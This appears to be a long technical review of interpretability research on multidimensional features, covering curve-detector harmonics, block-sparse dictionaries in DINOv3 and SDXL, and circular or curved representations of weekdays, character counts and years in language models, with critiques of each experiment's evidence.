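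This tuning curve has no third harmonic, so it can't explain the whole result, but narrower bumps can. The table compares three simple families with the published measurements, including those for the response that enters the curve block. We chose the width of the tents to match that response.

| Response | 1st harmonic | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine followed by a ReLU | 84% | 15% | 0% | 1% |
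| The same, with an echo of height 0.2 at 180° | 70% | 28% | 0% | 1% |
| Tents reaching 48° either side | 44% | 31% | 16% | 6% |
| Input to the curve block | 44% | 26% | 17% | 7% |
| Output of the curve block | 59% | 18% | 12% | 7% |

The tents come close to matching the input without further adjustment. An exact match would be surprising, because real curve detectors aren't evenly spaced and don't have identical tents. But in 2020 *Curve Detectors* reported a roughly Gaussian bump for each unit, and bumps of a plausible width produce most of this pattern. The block's output has a larger share in the first harmonic than its input does, so the block doesn't preserve all parts of the response equally.

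### What the null test rules out

A Fourier analysis can describe any response to a rotating curve, including noise. Fel and colleagues therefore passed two artificial inputs through the trained block. One contained only the first harmonic, and the other added random noise to it, with as much variance as the higher harmonics had in the real input.

The output had no variance in the second and third harmonics with the pure input and about 0.04% in each with the noisy one, compared with 18% and 12% for the real curves. The block was active at every orientation, so it acted as a fixed linear map, which can change the sizes of harmonics but can't create new ones. The higher harmonics must therefore come from the network.

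This is a sound test of whether the harmonics are noise, but it doesn't compare them with ordinary bump-shaped tuning. To make that comparison, we would measure the tuning curves of the ten units, simulate a family with those curves, and pass its responses through the same block. Any harmonic much stronger in the real network than in the simulation would be a new finding.

Researchers could also test whether later layers use the harmonics separately. They could remove the plane of the second harmonic and check whether detectors that respond the same way after a half-turn lose more of their response than other detectors.

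The higher harmonics could be useful even if they come from bumps. If a network used only (cos θ, sin θ) and added two equally strong curves at opposite orientations, their vectors would cancel. In the second harmonic, the two curves have identical vectors, so they add up. The same principle applies to Chen and colleagues' disc, where locating several points at once requires finer patterns. It is an open question whether InceptionV1 uses its harmonics this way.

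### The claim about 180 degrees

Fel and colleagues also say that their second harmonic explains why some families of curve detectors repeat every 180 degrees, an observation they credit to Olah and colleagues (2020). Olah and colleagues do describe features that repeat after half a turn, but their examples are edge and line detectors. Their ten curve detectors cover the full 360 degrees, which doesn't quite match Fel and colleagues' description.

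*Curve Detectors* reports that curve detectors in the layers before 3b have echoes, meaning that they also respond to curves at the opposite orientation. This is the closest case among curve detectors to a response that repeats every 180 degrees, but it doesn't repeat because the two peaks have different heights.

The two cases are related through their harmonics. If a unit has an echo of height e, its tuning curve is r(φ) + e × r(φ + 180°). The echo multiplies every odd harmonic by 1 − e and every even one by 1 + e. With e = 0.2, the share of the second harmonic in the cosine example rises from 15% to 28%. At e = 1, the odd harmonics disappear and the tuning curve repeats every 180 degrees, like that of a line detector.

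Units with 180-degree symmetry have a second harmonic and no first one. This follows from the definition of that symmetry, so it doesn't show that line detectors take their input from the curve block.

### Blocks in DINOv3

Fel and colleagues trained BSFs on activation vectors from the final layer of DINOv3, where each vector represents a patch of the image. DINOv3 is a self-supervised vision transformer that Meta released in 2025, and researchers had no list of known families to look for in it. Most of the examples use three-dimensional blocks.

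One block covers the parts of an arch. In its subspace, patches from the bottom of an arch are at one end and patches from the top are at the other, whether the arch is in a viaduct or a church. Another block runs from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets, and images optimised for points along the path change smoothly from one to the other. Both are continuous families in a broad sense, but their members aren't related by a simple transformation such as rotation.

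The lighting experiment is more controlled. The researchers rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun around and above them, then looked for blocks whose contributions changed with the light. Two stood out, one for the amount of sunlight on the object and one for the amount of cast shadow. Both were active for all twelve models. At every height of the sun, the norm of the sunlight block followed the true brightness as the sun moved.

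The researchers set the lighting themselves, so this result is better evidence of what a block represents than a gallery of photographs. They searched thousands of blocks for the best fits, but a chance match would be unlikely to hold for so many objects and sun positions. The result is weaker evidence that lighting needs a block, because brightness appeared in the norm, a single number that one SAE atom can also represent. Fel and colleagues say that an SAE would split lighting among many atoms, but they don't show an SAE's response to the same scenes.

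They also looked for the single block that best detected each ImageNet category. Blocks did better than SAE atoms at every sparsity level tested. Some of this advantage may come from the test, which fits the best direction within each block, while an SAE atom has only one direction.

Maps of where blocks are active were also smoother than maps for atoms, about five times smoother for four-dimensional blocks at one setting. We would expect this if neighbouring patches lie at different places on the same manifold, because an SAE may switch between atoms from one patch to the next while the same block stays active.

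### Steering an image generator

None of these results shows that a model uses its blocks. To test whether one does, Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF on SDXL, a text-to-image model. They prompted SDXL for a pretzel and, during four steps of generation, fixed one 16-dimensional block at values it had taken on real inputs. Different values produced pretzels with different twists and braids.

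They also fitted a flexible two-dimensional grid to the cloud of activations in a block and generated an image for each point on the grid. Nearby points gave similar images. For hats, the brim, crown and angle varied across the grid, and for coffee, the milk pattern, spoon and cup varied. Neither axis had a single meaning, which we might expect if the concept isn't made up of two separate features.

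The experiment shows that these blocks affect what SDXL draws, but not how much better they are than the alternatives, because the evidence is a selection of images. Fixing a random 16-dimensional subspace, or a group of 16 SAE atoms, might also vary the pretzel. Fel and colleagues argue that staying in the dense part of a block keeps the images realistic, but they infer this from their assumptions and don't measure it. A comparison that scored realism and variety for changes of equal size would be much more convincing.

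### Does the method find only what it assumes?

A BSF can describe activations only with subspaces, so even if a model contained only one-dimensional features, the BSF could still put several in each block. Reconstruction error wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the extra coefficients can only help reconstruction. In the DINOv3 experiments, reconstruction improved with more blocks, more active blocks and larger blocks.

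Fel and colleagues answer this objection with *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation vector to a given accuracy. It has four parts:

total = which blocks are active + their coefficients + the remaining error + a share of the dictionary

Larger blocks leave less error but need more coefficients, so unnecessary dimensions now carry a penalty. The researchers chose the target accuracy by degrading DINOv3's activations until its performance suffered. Classification and segmentation were almost unaffected when 80% of the variance remained, but depth estimation needed about 90%.

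Blocks save bits mainly in the first part. Suppose that a dictionary has 4,096 blocks of three directions and 16 blocks are active. Naming the active blocks takes

log₂ C(4096, 16) ≈ 148 bits

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An SAE with the same 12,288 directions and 48 active atoms would need log₂ C(12288, 48) ≈ 449 bits.

At 80% accuracy, the Grassmannian BSF gave shorter descriptions than an SAE at every dictionary width and sparsity level tested. The best block size was between two and four dimensions. This answers the objection, because a three-dimensional block shortens the description only if it saves more bits than its extra coefficients use.

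However, the main comparison uses the same number of entries and active entries for both dictionaries, so a dictionary of three-dimensional blocks has three times as many directions as the SAE. The 449-bit figure also assumes that all sets of atoms are equally likely. If an SAE's atoms tend to be active in groups, a better code could use fewer bits, and regrouping the atoms after training might recover some of the savings.

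The result also depends on the type of BSF. For the vanilla version, the best block size was between one and three, so in some settings a single direction did as well as any larger block. Fel and colleagues caution that the minima are shallow and that only the overall trend is reliable.

Fel and colleagues' second piece of evidence is the *stable rank*, the total variance of a block's coefficients divided by the variance along its strongest direction. It is 1 if a block uses one direction and 3 if it uses three equally. When they allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average stable rank levelled off at about three. They conclude that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions.

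But the stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. If we assume that each harmonic in the curve block splits its variance equally between two perpendicular directions, the strongest direction has about 29.5% of the variance. The stable rank is then about 1/0.295, or 3.4, even though the first three harmonics occupy six dimensions.

Another measure, the *effective rank*, gives more weight to weaker directions. For DINOv3 with 16-dimensional blocks, the effective rank was roughly 10 for the vanilla and Grassmannian BSFs and about 2.7 for the group lasso BSF. So most of the variance lies in two to four dimensions, but that range doesn't describe how many directions a typical block uses.

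Half of the features in the artificial data were single directions, so that data could provide a direct check. If BSFs with 16-dimensional blocks gave those features a stable rank close to 1, the higher ranks in DINOv3 would be much better evidence of multidimensional concepts. If the blocks combined unrelated directions instead, the average stable rank for DINOv3 would be partly a result of the method.

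One team ran all these experiments. It is based mainly at Goodfire and includes Nick Cammarata, who also led the original work on curve detectors. The team has released its code, so other researchers can repeat the experiments on different networks. An independent replication would be most useful if it compared BSFs with SAEs that had the same number of directions, and trained each from several random starting points to see whether the same blocks appear each time. Fel and colleagues suspect that applying blocks directly to language or video would impose the wrong structure, because these data also vary over time.

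## Curved feature arrangements in language models

Researchers have found rings and bent lines in language models for calendar terms, colours, dates and positions in a line of text. It isn't obvious that a language model should arrange anything along a curve, because text consists of separate tokens, with no word halfway between Monday and Tuesday, for example. In some of these cases, interventions show that the model's output depends on where the activation lies.

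### Weekdays and months on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* begins by defining when several dimensions count as a single feature. Engels and colleagues call a multidimensional feature *reducible* if rotating its axes can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. A circle can't be split either way, because knowing cos θ narrows sin θ to two possible values, and cos θ and sin θ are both nonzero at almost every angle.

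To find irreducible features, the researchers grouped SAE atoms that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time, and scored each result on the two criteria. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century ranked among the top 28 of 1,000. Weekdays and months lay around a circle in calendar order in both GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first mostly showed how strongly the feature was active.

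The researchers then tested whether models use these circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have them without being able to do this arithmetic.

For Mistral and Llama, researchers fitted a linear map from the activations at the token naming the day to (cos θ, sin θ), with the seven days evenly spaced around the circle. They then set these two coordinates to the values for a different day and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt naming that different day. When they set the coordinates to points inside and outside the circle,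 Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

Two dimensions therefore carry most of the information the model needs about the starting day. The experiment doesn't show how the model adds the two days, which it could do without rotating the circle.

### Counting characters in a line

The most complete study of a curve in a language model is Gurnee and colleagues' work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many documents in the model's training data have a fixed line width, so it sometimes has to predict a line break as the next token. To do so, it has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, although tokens aren't labelled with their lengths.

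The researchers took ordinary prose, removed the line breaks and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks reliably at every width. The researchers then averaged the activity of each feature in a large dictionary at each character count, and found ten features with smooth tuning curves. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Features for higher counts were active over wider ranges, and usually two features were active at once.

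They also averaged the whole activation vector at each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. The earlier loop of tents had corners for the same reason.

Dictionaries of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges, so larger dictionaries did not divide the curve into more pieces. Some features did, however, split according to line width. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the pattern. A perfect circle has no such anchor, so this result may not apply to rings.

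Two interventions connect the curve to the model's line-break predictions. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the model's errors only where the next token should have been a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, the researchers replaced the average activation for that count with the average for other counts. Making this replacement in only those six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a break.

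### Computing with the curve

To detect whether a line is nearly full, the model must compare the current count with the line width, which it stores at earlier line breaks. *Attention heads*, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, make this comparison. A head multiplies the vectors at the current token and an earlier token by learned matrices. The inner product of the results determines how much attention the earlier token receives.

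We can simplify the curve to a circle to see how this works. Suppose that the model stores the count i as (cos ωi, sin ωi) and the width w in the same way. If the head's matrices rotate one circle by the angle ωε, the score is

score = cos(ω(w − i − ε))

The score is largest when ε characters remain (w = i + ε), so the same head works for every line width. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the score would be proportional to i × w, which keeps growing as the line gets longer instead of peaking when ε characters remain.

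More dimensions make the peak sharper. Let ω be 2° per character, and compare a single circle with the average score over three circles, which turn at one, two and three times that rate:

| Characters away from the best match | One circle (two dimensions) | Three circles (six dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 45 | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| 65 | −0.64 | 0.02 |

With three circles, the score falls below zero and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues found such rebounds, which they call *ringing*, throughout the model's counting representations. Ringing does little harm here because attention strongly favours the highest score. The circles only approximate the real curve, but the corresponding Fourier components explain at most 10 percentage points less variance than the same number of principal components.

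In the real model, several heads rotate the curve by different amounts. One head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Each head's output varies mainly along one line, but together the outputs trace a two-dimensional curve that separates all the relevant values.

The model then compares the remaining space with the length of the predicted next word. It stores these two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real data, a boundary fitted to average activations in three dimensions scored a randomly chosen line break higher than a randomly chosen non-break about 91% of the time.

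Attention heads also compute the character count. Some heads in the first layer estimate it from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct for longer or shorter tokens. Each head's output lies approximately along a single line, but different heads respond over different ranges, so the sum of their outputs follows a curve. The second layer refines the estimate.

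The researchers used this account to design a kind of visual illusion. Some of the counting heads also respond to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into an ordinary line drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and many of the most disruptive were symbols used in code. Pairs that distracted the heads more also tended to affect the prediction more, as the account implies.

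### Years and weekdays in Llama 3.1

Bhalla and colleagues looked at a wider range of concepts in less detail. They trained five types of SAE, which enforce sparsity in different ways, on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and analysed only the SAEs that explained at least 85% of the variance. For each concept, they used sentences in which little else changed, such as "They are {age} years old", and recorded the activation at the last token.

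For each concept, Bhalla and colleagues added the most useful atoms one at a time and measured how much of the concept's variance these atoms explained together. The explained variance levelled off only with far more atoms than the concept's embedding dimension, so the SAEs didn't achieve compact capture, and the researchers classify the result as dilution. On the weekday ring, different atoms dominated near different days. For years, some atoms carried information about the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years.

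An atom for years that end in 7 covers one position on a circle of digits rather than one stretch of a timeline, which fits the researchers' description of the years as a helix. Tokenization may cause part of this pattern. If the tokenizer splits a year so that the last token is only the final digit, the activation there would represent that digit even if the model had no concept of time.

The paper's method for regrouping atoms by when they fire found known groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a new group related to measurement error and uncertainty in scientific text. The new group is a useful lead, but the paper doesn't report an intervention on it.

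They did intervene on several of the known concepts. For temperature, they divided the values into bins, found the centre of each bin's activations and moved an activation in small steps from one centre to the next. The probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly as the activation moved. They got similar results when they moved between the centres for different weekdays and between those for different colours.

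The activations at this layer clearly affect the output. But the path visited the bins in order of temperature, so we would expect the words to appear in that order even if the regions between the bin centres represented nothing. A smooth change in the output probabilities is also weak evidence, because a language model's output probabilities vary continuously with its activations. A better test would compare this path with a straight line from the coldest centre to the hottest.

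### Release years that don't appear in the prompt

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) studies how Llama 2 7B represents release years that the input doesn't mention. The inputs were names of songs, films and books, such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", so any information about the release date had to come from the model.

An ordinary linear probe tries to predict the year z from an activation vector x. Modell's probe also learns *which function* of the year to predict. It looks for a smooth function f, a direction w and a constant b that minimise

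Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)²

plus penalties for complexity. The probe fixes the mean and variance of f, since otherwise f could simply be zero. It then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A second stage finds the direction u in which the activations change with each function. Together these give a curve:

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

For an angle stored as (cos θ, sin θ), the probe would find scaled versions of cosine and sine, and φ would be a circle.

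Modell fitted the probe to half of 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020 and tested it on the other half. The probe best predicted a function that was almost the year itself, but it could predict several others too. Modell then rotated five of these functions to make them easier to interpret, and they roughly separated the decades. On the test set, they explained between 34% and 44% of the variance, so the model's representation of decades is real but imprecise. A similar analysis of 17,381 places in the United States separated many of the states.

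Modell tried to influence the model's answers by adding a multiple of φ(z) for a target year to the activation at the end of a title. Doing this in some early and middle layers made the model more likely to give a year within two years of the target. The effect fell sharply after layer 15 and disappeared by layer 20. The curve therefore contains directions that affect the answer. Comparing these results with those from the straight direction for "year" would show whether the curve's bends matter.

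The method assumes that the year is independent of everything else in the activation. This is doubtful for music, because the popularity of styles changes over time. A direction for disco, for example, would predict a bump in the 1970s even if it weren't part of a representation of time.

### Why text produces these shapes

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the curves to how often words occur near each other. Their theory concerns word embedding models, which give each word one vector based on these statistics. The models approximately represent the largest eigenvectors of a matrix with entries

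Mᵢⱼ ≈ log [Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)]

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. An entry is high if two words occur together more often than they would if they occurred independently.

Karkada and colleagues found that, for the names of months, the entries of the matrix M depend mostly on how many months separate the two words. They call this *translation symmetry*. For example, March and April are related in much the same way as August and September. This symmetry makes M circulant, so its eigenvectors are waves, as in the evenly spaced detector families described earlier.

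We can see the effect with made-up numbers for the seven days of the week. Let M be 1 for a day with itself, 0.5 for days one apart, 0.2 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. After centring, the first two principal components form a circle and account for 62% of the variance. The next two pairs of components account for 25% and 14%. The example builds in a circle only by counting Sunday as one day from Monday.

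Years don't wrap around, so their components are waves along a line segment. The first rises from one end to the other, and later ones go up and down more often. The predicted shapes closely matched those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. The proofs cover only the embeddings, so the match in language models is empirical.

When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, the circle of months survived at moderate embedding sizes. They explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, which also influences many other words. If "snow" often appears with both December and January, it can help place them near each other even when no sentence names both. The data shape these arrangements in much the same way as image statistics seem to favour oriented filters. Word embeddings therefore have calendar circles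 even though they don't do calendar arithmetic.

### Arches from shapeless data

Plots of principal components have a more general problem, which statisticians call the arch or horseshoe effect. If a point takes 150 random steps in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearby positions on its path are similar because only a few steps separate them, but the path has no other structure. The first principal component of these positions is still approximately half a cosine wave and the second is a full one, so plotting one against the other produces a parabola.

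The first three components account for about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, and the first six together account for 91%. Gurnee and colleagues found 95% for their 150 averages, which is not much higher. So a smooth curve with most of its variance in six components doesn't by itself show that a model has learned a special low-dimensional shape.

Similarities between the original vectors are a better check. For the random path, the inner product between two centred positions falls steadily as they get further apart. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the similarity between feature directions falls below zero and then becomes positive again at greater distances. Packing many counts into a few dimensions explains this oscillation, known as ringing, but the random path doesn't.

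A random path generally wouldn't return to its start, so the closed rings for weekdays and months show that the model represents the end of each cycle as close to the beginning. But we would expect a ring from any set of similarities that depend only on distance around a cycle.

Interventions provide the strongest answer to the objection that the arch exists only in the plot. Changing the count in the six-dimensional subspace changes the model's prediction, and the rotated curves in the attention heads explain how the model finds the end of a line.

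### A ring or seven separate states

Olah's test for a continuous feature was to look for inputs that fall between its known values. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports such inputs for Mistral 7B. The model's activations shifted towards the previous day for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and towards the next day for phrases such as "very late on Monday".

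Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts in *Spokes, not a Ring* but interpreted them differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, stating a clock time moved a weekday by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

They then moved activations along the ring, up to halfway to the next day, and asked the model to predict an hour. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activations equally far in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between early and late times, changed the prediction by between one and two hours. So the model represents the time of day mostly outside the ring.

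The researchers also considered whether points between two days could represent uncertainty about which day is meant. As the prompts made the day less certain, activations mostly moved towards the centre, along the spoke for one of the two days.

The results of steering along the ring depend on the layer. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations at a constant speed in layer 28, the output changed fairly smoothly. In layer 2, it changed little near each day and quickly between days. Smooth changes at a late layer may therefore reflect how directly that layer affects the output. Bhalla and colleagues worked at layer 19 of the same model, so the smooth changes they found don't show that the points between weekdays are meaningful.

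Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states for the weekdays, arranged in a circle. The experiment with clock times supports this best. The evidence from steering speed is less certain, because much of the step pattern arises from having weekday names among the possible outputs. Weekdays are also an unusually discrete concept, so the result may not extend to colours or temperatures. With character counts, real inputs fill the curve between the features, because each feature covers many counts and ordinary text contains all of them.

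### Order imposed by templates

A template can make an arrangement look more important than it is. If only the temperature changes between 150 sentences, the main principal components have to reflect something related to temperature, even if temperature plays only a small part in ordinary text. A researcher who knows the right order can then join the points into a curve.

Several results avoid this problem. Engels and colleagues found the calendar circles by searching dictionaries trained on general text, and Karkada and colleagues found them in word embeddings, which involve no prompts. Modell didn't write the titles in that study, and they don't contain the years. But the probe receives the years during training, so the evidence comes from its predictions for titles outside the training set.

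Gupta and colleagues took nearly 50,000 excerpts of ordinary web text that ended in a weekday and projected the activations at that word onto the plane of the ring. Activations for the same day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, while the centres of neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This reduced the spread to 0.23 and left seven clear clusters in the order of the week.

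The representations of the seven days are therefore also arranged in calendar order in natural text. But the surrounding words shift all seven together by a large amount, and this shift can be missed when every example uses the same template.

### When one direction seems to be enough

Many features in language models look one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible multi-dimensional features and found few that they could interpret. They couldn't tell whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or were missed by their method. Bhalla and colleagues' comparison of grouping methods makes the last explanation plausible. For colours, weekdays and temperature, the atoms that belonged together couldn't be identified from their directions, so a search based on direction could miss many rings.

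A good linear probe can also make a curve look like a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues could predict the character count from a single direction with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. But half a cosine wave, like the first component of the random path, also predicts position along the path with an R² of

96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986

The close agreement is a coincidence, because the probe could combine all the dimensions of the activation. Still, a high R² for one direction does not rule out a curve.

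Modell's additional functions are a better test. If activations depended on the year only through a straight line, x = uz + noise, no linear readout of x could predict a function of the year that is uncorrelated with the year itself. The probe did predict such functions on new titles, so the average activations must follow a curve as the year changes, although musical styles may cause some of the curvature.

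A curve also has a practical advantage for counting. To place 150 counts along one ray, a model would need either very long vectors for high counts or very small gaps between neighbours. A curve can separate nearby counts while keeping the vectors at similar lengths. This advantage is smaller for concepts that have only a few values or that the model only needs to represent roughly, so we shouldn't expect every ordered concept to need several dimensions.

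### Changing the input in images and in text

Researchers can rotate a photograph by any angle while its content stays the same, so they can trace a curve detector's response almost continuously. They can seldom vary text this way, because replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday" is a discrete step, and adding "very late" changes the wording as well as the time.

For weekdays, the closest equivalent to rotating an image is Gupta and colleagues' set of seven versions of each excerpt. Replacing each day with the next moves the activation about one place around the ring, whatever the surrounding text. This is approximate equivariance, but only for seven steps. It can't show what lies between the days, whereas rotating an image by 10° can show what lies between curve detectors spaced 36° apart.

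Rewrapping text is the best exception. Gurnee and colleagues could change the character count at each word by changing the line width, without changing the words. They had 150 counts and only ten features, so they could measure each feature's tuning curve at many points, as the Circuits researchers did with drawn curves.

The count features form a family and lie on a curve, but they lack the rotational symmetry that made the first families in vision easy to recognise. They also differ from one another more than curve detectors do, which are nearly copies. Their ranges widen as the count increases, and a line has a beginning, so adding ten characters doesn't simply shift each feature's activity to the next feature and the last one's back to the first.
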